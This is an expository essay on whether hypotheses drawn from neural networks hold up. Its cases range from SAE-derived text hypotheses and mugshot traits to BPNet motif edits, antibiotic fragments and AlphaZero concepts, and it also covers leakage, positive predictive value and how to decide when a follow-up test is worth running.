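The fourth grade depends on what other people expect. Suppose the shadow hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and, if true, gives the predicted result with probability 0.95. If the prediction is only that older patients with the shadow fall ill more often than younger ones without it, cardiologists would expect the same result anyway, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. Success then raises the chance to

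(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10.5%.

Suppose the prediction is that the shadow raises the risk among people under 50 with normal hearts and normal blood pressure. If accepted theory gives that a probability of 0.05, success raises the chance that the pattern is real to 68%. But the 0.05 must include the chance that an unnoticed bias produces the same result. Cardiology has no theory of which patients staff X-ray in bed, so the use of a portable machine could produce a result that surprises cardiologists but isn't evidence about the heart.

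None of the four tests can show that the network learned the pattern. If a hypothesis succeeds when scored without the network, the pattern exists in the data, so it is not merely a product of the reading method.

### Headlines, reviews and speeches

HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, produces hypotheses of this kind from text. They turn each text into a list of 1,536 numbers with an existing embedding model, train a small SAE on those lists, and use lasso regression to select the 20 features that best predict an outcome. GPT-4o then reads texts on which a feature is strongly or weakly active and describes the difference. To test these descriptions, a smaller language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether each held-out text fits each description, without using the SAE. They then regress the outcome on all 20 sets of answers to find which hypotheses help predict it beyond what the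 others contribute, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025.

| Texts | Outcome | Training items | Held-out items | Significant, out of 20 | Accuracy of all 20 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of Upworthy headlines | Which headline got more clicks | 8,800 | 4,400 | 15 | AUROC 0.69 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | Star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 15 | *R*² 0.76 |
| Speeches in the US Congress, 2005–07 | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 12,000 | 15 | AUROC 0.70 |

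Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. This is good evidence that the result is not due to chance. Five hypotheses from a previous study of the headlines gave an AUROC of 0.59, and adding the 15 new ones raised it to 0.70. Headlines that mention surprise or shock drew more clicks, and those that ask the reader a question drew fewer.

All three tests were of the first grade, which leaves open whether the hypotheses would hold under other conditions. For the speeches, the hypothesis with the largest separation in favour of Republicans, 0.30, was that a speech contains the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Two others concerned Senate hearings and the scheduling of votes. These hypotheses probably describe being in the majority more than being Republican, because Republicans held the majority in that Congress and the majority's leaders manage the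 chamber's business. The hypotheses would pass on any random split of the 2005–07 speeches, but I expect them to weaken or reverse on speeches from 2007, when Democrats took control.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method by letting researchers name other variables to take into account when the regression selects features. This helps with variables such as a patient's age, as long as they vary independently enough of the outcome. It could not help with the speeches, because party and majority status coincided for every Republican and Democrat in that Congress. Separating the two requires speeches from another period.

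The curators of the Upworthy headline archive had reported a fault in one range of the data, and Movva and colleagues removed 28,000 rows. If nobody had noticed the fault, a random split would have put faulty rows in both the training and held-out sets, so testing on the held-out set would not have revealed it.

### Mugshots

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Using records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the researchers trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mugshot. Its AUROC was only 0.625, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from anything, and the mugshot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation the study's models could predict.

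To find out which facial features the network was using, the researchers used a second network to alter mugshots so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell while the face otherwise changed as little as possible. Paid participants saw pairs of these images and guessed which face the first network rated more likely to be jailed. Their accuracy started a little above 50% and, with feedback, reached nearly 70%. They then described the difference in words, and many wrote "well-groomed". The researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, and participants named a second trait, "heavy-faced".

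Ludwig and Mullainathan did not name the traits themselves, because they might have seen their own ideas in the pictures, as people do in ink blots. Pairs of real photographs would not have worked either. If faces varied in 40 independent yes-or-no traits and only one affected the judge, two random faces would differ in about 20 traits, each a candidate explanation.

Other participants rated real mugshots for grooming without using the network. The best-groomed quarter of defendants had a detention rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the worst-groomed quarter. Defendants with heavier faces were also detained less often, and that gap was 7 points. For comparison, detention rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences differed by 4.8 points. The grooming and heavy-face gaps remained after controls for demographic characteristics and for facial traits known from psychology.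 When people played the judge with randomly altered photographs, their decisions shifted in the same directions.

This is strong evidence that the two traits are associated with judges' decisions in that county. Judges in other places may respond differently, and local practice could produce part of the gap. If officers there photographed people accused of more serious offences after a longer time in custody, those people would look less groomed whatever the judge thought of their appearance. Mugshots from a county with different booking procedures would test this. Participants can also name only what they already have words for, and no new data can remove that limit.

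### Tumours and butterflies

In a case from pathology, experts learned to see what a network had found. In 2021 Wulczyn and colleagues used a network that predicts survival from images of bowel tumours to identify an unfamiliar feature, tumour cells lying next to fat. In 2023 L'Imperio and colleagues reported that pathologists could learn to score this feature by eye in colon-cancer patients who were new to the network, and that it was associated with worse survival. The pathologists' scores tested the hypothesis itself, and because the patients were new, this is a test of at least the second grade. The finding is also usable in medicine, since a pathologist needs only a microscope to look for the feature. The study does not show that the fat affects the tumour.

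Work on ecology images has not yet reached this stage. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the activations of an image network. They first checked them on everyday scenes in which people had labelled the objects. About 26% of the object classes had a feature that matched them reasonably well, compared with 8% for principal component analysis. The SAEs had trained on different images, and the labels were used only for evaluation, so they could not have influenced the features.

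For *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different subspecies mimic one another, they ranked each feature by how well it separates two subspecies:

selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|.

A feature with an AUROC of 0.95 therefore scores 0.9. The ranking used only the subspecies labels, and it put features that match known distinguishing marks near the top. Biologists already knew these marks, so the result tests the method rather than a new hypothesis. It does not show how often a highly ranked feature that matches no known mark is a real trait. Photographers may have used different backgrounds or lighting for different subspecies, and a feature for the background could then rank just as high. Beattie and colleagues leave the discovery of unknown traits to future work. The next step would be to describe one unmatched feature in words and have a biologist look for it on specimens from another collection.

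### Accurate orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits show how wrong a hypothesis can be when the network behind it predicts almost perfectly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its *R*² was above 0.9999, where

*R*² = 1 − (average squared error)/(variance of the true values).

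This sounds like proof that the model had learned how planets move, but positions are easy to predict over short intervals. For time steps of length Δ*t*,

next position ≈ current position + (current − previous position) + Δ*t*² × acceleration.

Gravity enters only through the last term. For a planet on Earth's orbit, treated as a circle and sampled weekly, leaving gravity out misplaces the planet by about 1.5% of its distance from the sun at each step and still gives an *R*² of about 0.9998. The transformer did better than this and also predicted well at six-month intervals, so it had learned more than straight-line extrapolation. But a high *R*² is only weak evidence that a model has learned about forces.

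Vafa and colleagues therefore tested the model on new tasks. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities (the state of the system) determine its future motion. They made 100 small datasets whose outputs depended only on the state, trained the model a little further on each, and examined its predictions for other inputs. A model whose knowledge was organised around the state should make similar predictions for similar states. This model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

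Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The program found a different nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems. One had the form cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true state, the same program recovered Newton's law, so the search method did not cause the failure.

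The researchers found something similar in Othello. Transformers trained on lists of moves usually predicted legal moves, but when they were trained further to output the board, their boards were often wrong while still allowing the correct set of next moves. The original training had rewarded predicting legal moves, and different boards can allow the same moves. This qualifies the earlier evidence from Othello-GPT, because a probe can read a board from a model's activations even if the model does not rely on the complete board when it learns something new.

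The orbit result shows that we can't infer a correct mechanism from accurate prediction. The transformer may still have contained information about forces, because the test measures what a model easily learns next, not everything in its activations. The test would also be hard to use in biology because it requires a proposed theory to compare the model with.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the design was to blame. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. In the finished model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the symbols' embeddings with an *R*² of only 0.86, and without good distances a model cannot calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise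 during training to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the model could see:

| Positions visible to the model | Probe for the force, *R*² | Probe for the shape of the ellipse, *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given only two positions of a planet, a model has to compute the acceleration. Given a hundred, it can fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, as Kepler did before Newton explained why planets move in ellipses. The models given more positions also predicted more accurately, so a researcher who chose the most accurate model would have found Kepler's description instead of Newton's.

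The reply shows convincingly that design choices influence what a network represents, but it is less convincing as evidence that the network learned Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, not on the extrapolation test that the original model failed. In their simpler simulations, every planet circled the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and a network with good coordinates is already close to representing the force. They also limited the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two, and a scientist who did not know the law would have no basis for that choice.

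Still, an ellipse correctly describes the orbit of a planet that circles the sun alone. It would not fit other data, such as the path of a comet that passes once and never returns, or the orbits of planets heavy enough to disturb one another, which Vafa and colleagues left out of their simulations.

### Leakage and revised hypotheses

Leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the model or the people forming the hypothesis, most simply through duplicates. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both parts of the data. They also kept all excerpts from one speech together. However, they did not describe separating the speakers, so one politician's speeches may appear in both parts. They sampled the Yelp reviews at random, so reviews of the same restaurant probably appear in both parts too.

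Medical data need the same care. If each patient has ten radiographs and researchers put a random 20% of the images in the test set, nearly every patient in the test set also appears in the training set. A shadow that the sick patients in the training set share by chance will then reappear in the test set, so the test cannot even rule out chance patterns.

An SAE can also leak information from the held-out data if researchers train it or name its features on the full dataset before splitting the data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids this by learning the SAE's dictionary from an outside collection of texts, then using that dictionary in formal statistical tests on the sample of interest. The candidate concepts therefore do not depend on the sample, although researchers still have to correct for how many they test.

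Researchers can also cause leakage without changing the model. Suppose the shadow hypothesis fails on the held-out patients. After examining the failures, the team narrows the claim to shadows with a blurred edge and tests it on the same patients. The held-out data have then helped form the hypothesis. With 100 patients who fell ill and 100 who did not, the AUROC of a useless hypothesis has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 20 useless and independent wordings would reach about 0.58 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.60. Researchers who report only the final wording would therefore present a chance result as a modest discovery.

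Researchers can reasonably revise a hypothesis after it fails, but they need new data to test the revised version. They can protect that test by writing down the hypothesis's wording, the scorer's instructions and the statistical test before anyone opens the held-out set, and then using the set only once. For heart failure, a fully prospective test takes five years. A hospital can get much of the same protection sooner by sealing some past patients' records before the analysis starts, though those records will contain whatever biases the hospital had when it made them.

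## Confirmation by experiment

Old records, even carefully sealed ones, cannot show what would have happened if the patients had received different treatment. Researchers can learn this from an experiment, because they decide who receives the treatment.

Suppose the lung shadow is a little fluid, and the researchers suspect that the fluid strains the heart. In the records, 20% of patients with the shadow develop heart failure, compared with 8% of the others. Let *Y*₁ be 1 if a patient would develop heart failure with the fluid present, and *Y*₀ be 1 if the patient would develop it without the fluid. The gap of 12 points is the sum of two parts:

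E[*Y*₁ − *Y*₀ | shadow] + (E[*Y*₀ | shadow] − E[*Y*₀ | no shadow]).

The first part is the effect of the fluid on the people who have it. The second is the difference that would remain if nobody had any fluid, perhaps because patients with the shadow are frailer. If 17% of them would have fallen ill even without the fluid, the fluid accounts for 3 points and frailty for 9. Observational data give only the sum. Suppose a drug clears the fluid, and a coin toss decides which patients with the shadow receive it. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including unrecorded traits, so a difference between them estimates the first part alone.

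The trial also tests the claim independently of the network, because a badly trained SAE or a biased set of old radiographs cannot change which patients develop heart failure. But the drug may affect more than the fluid. If it also lowers blood pressure, it could protect the heart even if the fluid was harmless.

### From feature to experiment

A feature is not yet something that a laboratory can test. Getting from one to the other takes five steps:

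1. State the hypothesis without reference to the network. "The shadow feature raises the risk score" is a claim about a model. "Fluid at the base of the lung contributes to heart failure" would be true or false even if nobody had trained one.
2. Derive a prediction that the rival explanations deny. If the shadow only marks frail patients or portable machines, clearing the fluid will not change the rate of heart failure. A prediction that patients with the shadow spend more time in hospital would be useless, because frailty implies it too.
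3. Choose the controls. An untreated group shows what happens anyway, and candidates that the method ranked low show whether the ranking means anything.
4. Fix the analysis: the outcome, the number of patients or cells, the statistical test, and the result that would count as failure.
5. Run the experiment, keep the people who measure the outcome from knowing which group is which, and report every candidate.

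Researchers may skip testing the low-ranked candidates because few laboratories want to spend money on hypotheses they expect to fail. Suppose biologists test the 20 genes that a method ranks highest and find that 8 of them affect how fast a cell grows. If 7 of the 20 lowest-ranked genes also do, the ranking was nearly worthless. If only 2 do, the ranking probably helped, because a random ranking would put at least 8 of the 10 successes in the top group only about 3% of the time.

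The experiment also needs a measurement that does not share the faults of the training data. Suppose a researcher mistook an enzyme's cutting preference, of the kind that Pampari and colleagues removed, for a rule of gene control. If the researcher edited the sequence in living cells and counted the cuts again, the cuts would change as the network predicted, and the experiment would seem to confirm the mistake. Measuring whether the nearby gene became more or less active would expose it.

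### Binding rules read from BPNet

One of the clearest tests of a pattern read from a network involves transcription factors, the proteins that control genes, in mouse embryonic stem cells. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, measured where four of them (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) attach to DNA, using ChIP-nexus, a method that locates a bound protein almost to the single DNA letter. They then trained a network called BPNet to predict the binding profile from 1,000-letter DNA sequences. On chromosomes held out from training, BPNet placed the peaks about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did.

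To read the network, they scored how much each letter contributed to the predicted binding and grouped the high-scoring stretches into motifs, the short sequences that particular proteins prefer. They next looked for rules about how motifs work together. They placed motif A in random DNA and recorded the height of the predicted binding peak, *h*_A. Then they added motif B at a distance *d* and recorded the new height, *h*_AB. If the ratio

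*h*_AB / *h*_A

exceeds 1, the network predicts that B helps the protein at A to bind. A Sox2 motif within about 35 letters strongly raised the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif did not raise that of Sox2. The predicted help for Nanog also rose and fell with distance, with a period of about 10.5 letters. DNA makes one turn of its helix in that length, so Nanog seems to bind best when the two motifs lie on the same side.

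These tests all intervened on the model. Avsec and colleagues also checked some of the findings against experimental data, without editing any cells. They had found motifs in BPNet for two proteins, Zic3 and Esrrb, that were not among the four in its training data, and new ChIP-nexus measurements of these proteins supported the motifs. They also used data from other researchers, who had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded which regions of DNA became less accessible. BPNet's map of motifs matched those regions better than the maps from two standard motif-finding programs.

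They then changed the DNA itself. In a region with both a Sox2 and a Nanog motif, they used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to replace two letters in one motif or the other. They grew three independent cell lines for each edit and measured the binding of both proteins:

| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost completely lost close by, reduced at the Nanog motif |
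| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, reduced around it |

BPNet had predicted all four results. Changing two letters in a Sox2 motif reduced Nanog binding, which would not be expected if the two proteins appeared together only because both gather wherever DNA is accessible. Damage from the editing itself is an unlikely cause, because the edit to the Nanog motif left Sox2 in place and binding at known control regions elsewhere in the genome stayed the same. The experiment again used ChIP-nexus. If the Nanog antibody also caught some Sox2, the signal at the Sox2 motif would vanish because Sox2 no longer bound there, but this would not explain the weaker signal at the Nanog motif.

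The result is strong evidence that Sox2 helps Nanog in this region. It is weaker evidence for a general rule, because Avsec and colleagues edited a single region, which they had selected for having both motifs and periodic Nanog binding. No edit changed the spacing between motifs, so the experiment supports the 10.5-letter rule only indirectly. A direct test would insert five letters between two Nanog motifs in one cell line and ten or eleven in another. Five letters would turn one motif to roughly the opposite side of the helix, and ten or eleven would bring it back around. If the rule is right, binding should fall with five letters and recover with ten or eleven, whereas if only distance matters, it should decline steadily.

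### Substructures of antibiotics

In a December 2023 *Nature* study, Felix Wong and colleagues looked for new antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections. They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium from growing and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. They then trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

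For compounds with good scores, they asked which part of the molecule was responsible. A search program removed atoms and bonds step by step, had the network score what remained, and looked for a small fragment that kept a high score by itself. In symbols, if *f* is the network's score and *G* the molecule, the program looks for a connected part *S* of *G* with

*f*(*S*) ≥ a chosen threshold and no more than a chosen number of atoms.

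Compounds that share such a fragment form a candidate class. The reading could easily have been wrong, since a bare fragment may be unlike anything the network saw in training, so its score may mean little. But a laboratory can test, without the network, the hypothesis that compounds with this fragment kill *S. aureus* and spare human cells.

Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds on bacteria and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes the fragments had suggested. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review, reports that one new class acted selectively against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and also worked in infected mice. A flaw in the reading method could not have produced these results, so the class's antibacterial activity is real. The fragment shows which part of the molecule mattered to the network's score, but not what that part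 does inside a cell, so it doesn't explain how the class kills bacteria.

### Features of protein and genome models

For protein and genome models, researchers have mostly matched features to what biologists already knew. The next table sorts several cases by the check behind them:

| What researchers read out | How they checked it | New intervention in the world |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in the protein model ESM-2 | Existing records of binding sites and structural motifs | No |
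| Motifs for 240 human transcription factors | Existing test-tube measurements | No |
| Cooperation between 138 pairs of motifs | Altered sequences fed to the trained networks | No |
| Fragment length in Pleiades | A second cohort | No |
| Sox2 helps Nanog to bind | Edited cells | Yes |
| Antibiotic substructures | Bacteria and mice | Yes |

The 240 transcription factors come from *JASPAR 2026*, the latest edition of a widely used database of binding motifs. Its curators trained a separate BPNet model on each of many human data sets, read out the motifs, and applied quality checks to ensure that independent test-tube evidence supported them. This filter makes the catalogue more reliable but limits discovery, because it rejects both artifacts and true motifs that no test-tube experiment has yet detected.

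The 138 pairs come from *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*. The researchers inserted pairs of motifs into background DNA and recorded the predictions of networks for 189 cell types. The p-values, corrected for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, therefore describe the behaviour of the networks rather than that of cells.

Newer work on BPNet makes more use of existing experiments. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) trained a network on the four proteins plus Zic3, and reanalysed published gene activity measurements from a cell line in which researchers can switch off a gene. In *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025), another group made new binding measurements in a different kind of mouse stem cell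 and used BPNet to propose motifs that several proteins of a signalling pathway bind in combination. Reusing old interventions takes little new lab work, but it can test only hypotheses that involve a gene researchers have already switched off.

Laboratory tests of claims based on features of a protein language model appear to be much rarer. A test would begin with a feature that is active at a place in a protein where the databases record nothing. Biologists would change the amino acids there and measure whether the protein still works. They would also need to change positions that evolution has preserved equally well but where the feature is inactive. Changes at well-preserved positions often damage a protein whatever those positions do, so without this comparison, a feature that merely tracked preservation would pass the test.

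Goodfire states that the experiments needed to establish a biological mechanism are outside the scope of its report on Alzheimer's disease. It presents interpretability as a tool for "hypothesis triage", or deciding which ideas to test in the laboratory first.

### AlphaZero and four grandmasters

The rules of chess define the game completely, so anyone can test whether a plan is good by playing it out, without experiments on patients or cells. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) used chess to find out whether people can learn something new from a neural network.

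AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the search chose with ones it rejected. They looked for a direction *v* in the activations with

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

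where *z*⁺ₜ are the activations along the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ₜ those along a rejected one. Among the directions that meet this condition, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which favours directions that involve few neurons. Each such direction is a candidate concept.

Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped significantly less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its direction more accurately than activations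 from human games could, and it removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

The second filter is a modest test of novelty. It shows that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but this could happen because AlphaZero reaches unusual positions, without it understanding anything that people don't. The opinions of strong players are better evidence. In one position AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that left a weakness near the enemy king, then retreated the bishop. The grandmaster had played the bishop straight to its final square and called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing it. Schut and colleagues note that provoking pawn weaknesses this way is not new. The unusual part was a queen sacrifice that the weakness made possible several moves later.

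Four grandmasters took part, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
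| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, that would still happen one time in 16, and counting how many improved can't give stronger evidence with only four players. Much of the gain came from the first player. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six, even if we treat the puzzles as independent.

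Besides chance, the grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, and Schut and colleagues mention that difficulty varied. The players may also have picked up AlphaZero's general tendency to play quiet, unorthodox moves without learning any particular concept. The experiment with the student network controlled for this, but the one with the grandmasters did not. A better experiment would teach each player half of the concepts, test them on all of the concepts, and randomly assign which puzzles come before the lesson and which come after.

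The study also counted a move as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it, so the score measured agreement with the network. The moves could have been checked independently, for instance by having strong engines play on from the grandmaster's move and from AlphaZero's and comparing the results. Without this check, a player who learned to copy one of AlphaZero's errors would have been counted as improving. Such errors are probably few, because AlphaZero plays far better than any person, but the same could not be assumed of a network that reads radiographs.

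The results from four grandmasters can show that some of the strongest players in the world chose AlphaZero's moves more often after a short lesson, but not how much a typical player would gain or whether the concept directions were necessary. The grandmasters might have learned as much from a random selection of AlphaZero's best games.

### The missing comparison

The same doubt applies to successful experiments, because a drug may work thanks to the network's accurate predictions while the pattern read from the network contributed nothing. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 compounds tested against the bacterium *E. coli* and found halicin, an antibiotic unlike the known ones. They tested compounds with high scores and didn't need to read any pattern out of the network. In 2025 a group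 used networks to generate new molecules and synthesised 24 of them. Seven acted selectively against bacteria, and two reduced infections in mice.

*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls the work by Wong and colleagues a significant advance over such "black-box" methods, because halicin came without a mechanistic explanation. It may be an advance in how well chemists can build on the result. Finding out whether reading the network also finds more drugs requires comparing success rates. Wong and colleagues provide part of that comparison, since active compounds were more common in the classes that came from fragments. But the fragment search scores pieces of molecules and doesn't use the network's activations, so its success is not evidence for methods that do, such as SAEs.

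The agreement between BPNet's predicted profiles and the measurements in edited cells mainly confirms the network's predictions, because anyone could have entered the edited sequence and obtained those profiles without knowing what a motif is. Interpreting the network contributed the choice of which two bases to change and a rule that biologists can state and apply elsewhere.

To find out what a reading adds, researchers would have to test hypotheses from several sources side by side:

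| Where the other hypotheses come from | What a better result for the reading would show |
|---|---|
| The same network's highest predictions, with nobody looking inside | The reading adds to prediction |
| Simple statistics on the same data | The network was worth training |
| Experts who have not seen the network | The result goes beyond what the field would have tried |
| Low-ranked or random candidates | The ranking is better than luck |

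The laboratory should receive equal numbers from each source, mixed and unlabeled. None of the studies described here did all of this. Avsec and colleagues compared their motif map with those of standard programs, but edited only motifs that BPNet had picked. Goodfire put methylation and cell types through the same selection procedure as fragment length, which is a fair comparison with existing ideas, but it did not carry out an intervention.

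One reason is the number of experiments required. Suppose 30% of hypotheses from the reading succeed, compared with 15% from another source. Researchers would need to test about 120 hypotheses from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. This is feasible for compounds, since Wong and colleagues tested 283, but if each hypothesis needed three edited cell lines, the comparison would take more than 700. If the success rates were equal, the reading would not be a faster way to find a molecule. It could still be useful, because a chemist can improve a molecule more easily if she knows which part matters.

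Researchers also have little reason to publish the readings that fail. Most of the experiments above appeared in papers that introduced a method, and such a paper needs an example that works. If thirty groups each tested one reading in the laboratory, three succeeded and only those three published, the literature would show a perfect record for a method that fails nine times in ten. Nobody knows how many failures go unpublished. Readers could work out a group's success rate if the group posted its full list of candidates before the first experiment and reported every outcome.

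## Which error rates scientific use can tolerate

Even if a group reported every outcome, readers would still have to decide whether its success rate was good enough. One true finding in ten would be a good rate for a list of compounds to try on bacteria but far too low for a textbook. The error rate scientists can tolerate depends on how many candidates are true to begin with, how much time and money a follow-up takes, how much harm a false belief does, and whether a later test will catch the error.

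### Positive predictive value

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive findings that are true. It depends on the power of the test, the threshold α, and the prior π, which is the share of candidates that are true before anyone tests them:

PPV = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α).

Suppose an SAE supplies 10,000 features and 100 of them reflect something real about the disease, so π is 1%. Researchers test all of them with 80% power and a threshold of 5%, then retest those that pass on new patients, with errors that are independent each time:

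| Tests passed | True features left | False features left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| 3 | 51 | 1 | 98% |

Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, write the same calculation as odds:

odds after a positive result = prior odds × power/α.

Here each pass multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05 = 16, so three passes take them from 1:99 to 16:99, then 256:99, then 4,096:99. Working in odds is convenient when people disagree about the prior. After one positive test, someone whose prior was 1 in 10 should give the finding a probability of 64%, and someone whose prior was 1 in 1,000 should give it 1.6%.

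The 14% is an average over everything that passes, and the chance is lower for a feature that only just passes. Bayarri and colleagues report that, under fairly general conditions, a p-value of exactly *p* multiplies the odds by at most 1/(−*e* × *p* × ln *p*). For *p* = 0.05 that is about 2.5, which would give the feature a chance of at most 2.4%. For *p* = 0.0001 the limit is about 400, and the chance could be as high as 80%. Researchers who report only that a feature was "significant" leave out this difference.

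### Tests that share a bias

The climb from 14% to 98% requires independent errors. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 false features respond to the portable X-ray machine, and the researchers draw every new sample from the same hospital. Those 200 will pass each time:

| Tests passed | True | False through the machine | False through luck | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 200 | 485 | 10% |
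| 2 | 64 | 200 | 24 | 22% |
| 3 | 51 | 200 | 1 | 20% |

The last test makes the list slightly worse because it removes some true features and none of the biased ones. If the researchers had instead run it on patients who were all imaged on a fixed machine, about 10 of the 200 would have passed and the share of true features would have risen to 82%.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, added bias to the formula as *u*, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. In his example, a team tests 100,000 genetic variants for a link with schizophrenia, and ten of the links are real. With 60% power and a 5% threshold, a variant that passes has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being one of the ten. If *u* is 10%, the chance falls to 4.4 in 10,000. He estimated that a finding from a good, large randomised trial is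 true about 85% of the time, and one from a well-powered exploratory study of disease patterns about 20% of the time.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) answered, in a critique with the same main title, that the argument was partly circular. The only kinds of study that reached a PPV above one half were those to which Ioannidis had given a prior of at least one half. He had also treated every significant result alike, whatever its p-value, and his bias term weakened even strong studies drastically. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations accept any threshold, and that they show something useful about bias. As the other errors shrink to nothing, the PPV approaches a ceiling of

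*R*/(*R* + *u*),

where *R* is the prior odds. With odds of 1:99 and *u* at 10%, the ceiling is 9%.

The critics seem right that this was not a proof about the published literature, since the result depends on values of *R* and *u* that nobody had measured. The formula is not in dispute. For a feature read from a network, the ceiling holds only while the tests share the bias. The same is true of the earlier limit on what agreement between networks can show.

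Replication by other teams has a similar limit. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated that if ten teams with only 20% power test a claim with prior odds of 1:100, at least five must get positive results before the PPV reaches 70%. Their calculation leaves out bias, and they warn that replication helps only if teams also report negative results.

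### When a follow-up is worth its cost

A candidate deserves a follow-up test when

probability that it is true × value of a true finding > cost of the test.

A candidate is worth testing if its probability of being true exceeds the cost of the test divided by the value of a true finding. For example, a $200 test that might reveal something worth $20,000 is worth running on any candidate with more than a 1% chance of being true. If the test often misses true candidates, that probability must first be multiplied by the test's power.

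Accepting a finding and acting on it is a similar decision, except that the loss comes from being wrong. Djulbegovic and Hozo (2007), in *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?*, show that it pays to accept a finding if its probability exceeds

*H*/(*B* + *H*),

where *B* is the net benefit of acting on a true finding and *H* the net harm of acting on a false one. The rule for follow-ups is a special case, in which *H* is the cost of the test and *B* is the value minus that cost.

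They apply it to a trial of chemotherapy added to radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus, which the investigators stopped early. By then 88% of the patients on radiotherapy alone had died, compared with 59% of those on both, and the combined treatment had itself killed 2%. The benefit was (88 − 59 − 2)/2 = 13.5 times the harm, so a 7% probability that the combination was better would have been enough to accept the result. If deaths from the treatment rose to 12%, their worst case, the ratio would be 1.4 and the threshold 41%. They put the probability that the combination was better at 95% in the first case and 80% in the second, where its margin of error overlapped the threshold's.

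The same approach works for features from a network. The figures here are invented, and the last column starts from a prior of 1 in 100 and uses the independent tests described above:

| Decision | Gain if true | Loss if false | Probability needed | Tests it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the feature on a shortlist for a cheap assay | $19,800 | $200 | 1% | 1 |
| Start a trial of the feature as a diagnostic marker | $8 million | $2 million | 20% | 2 |
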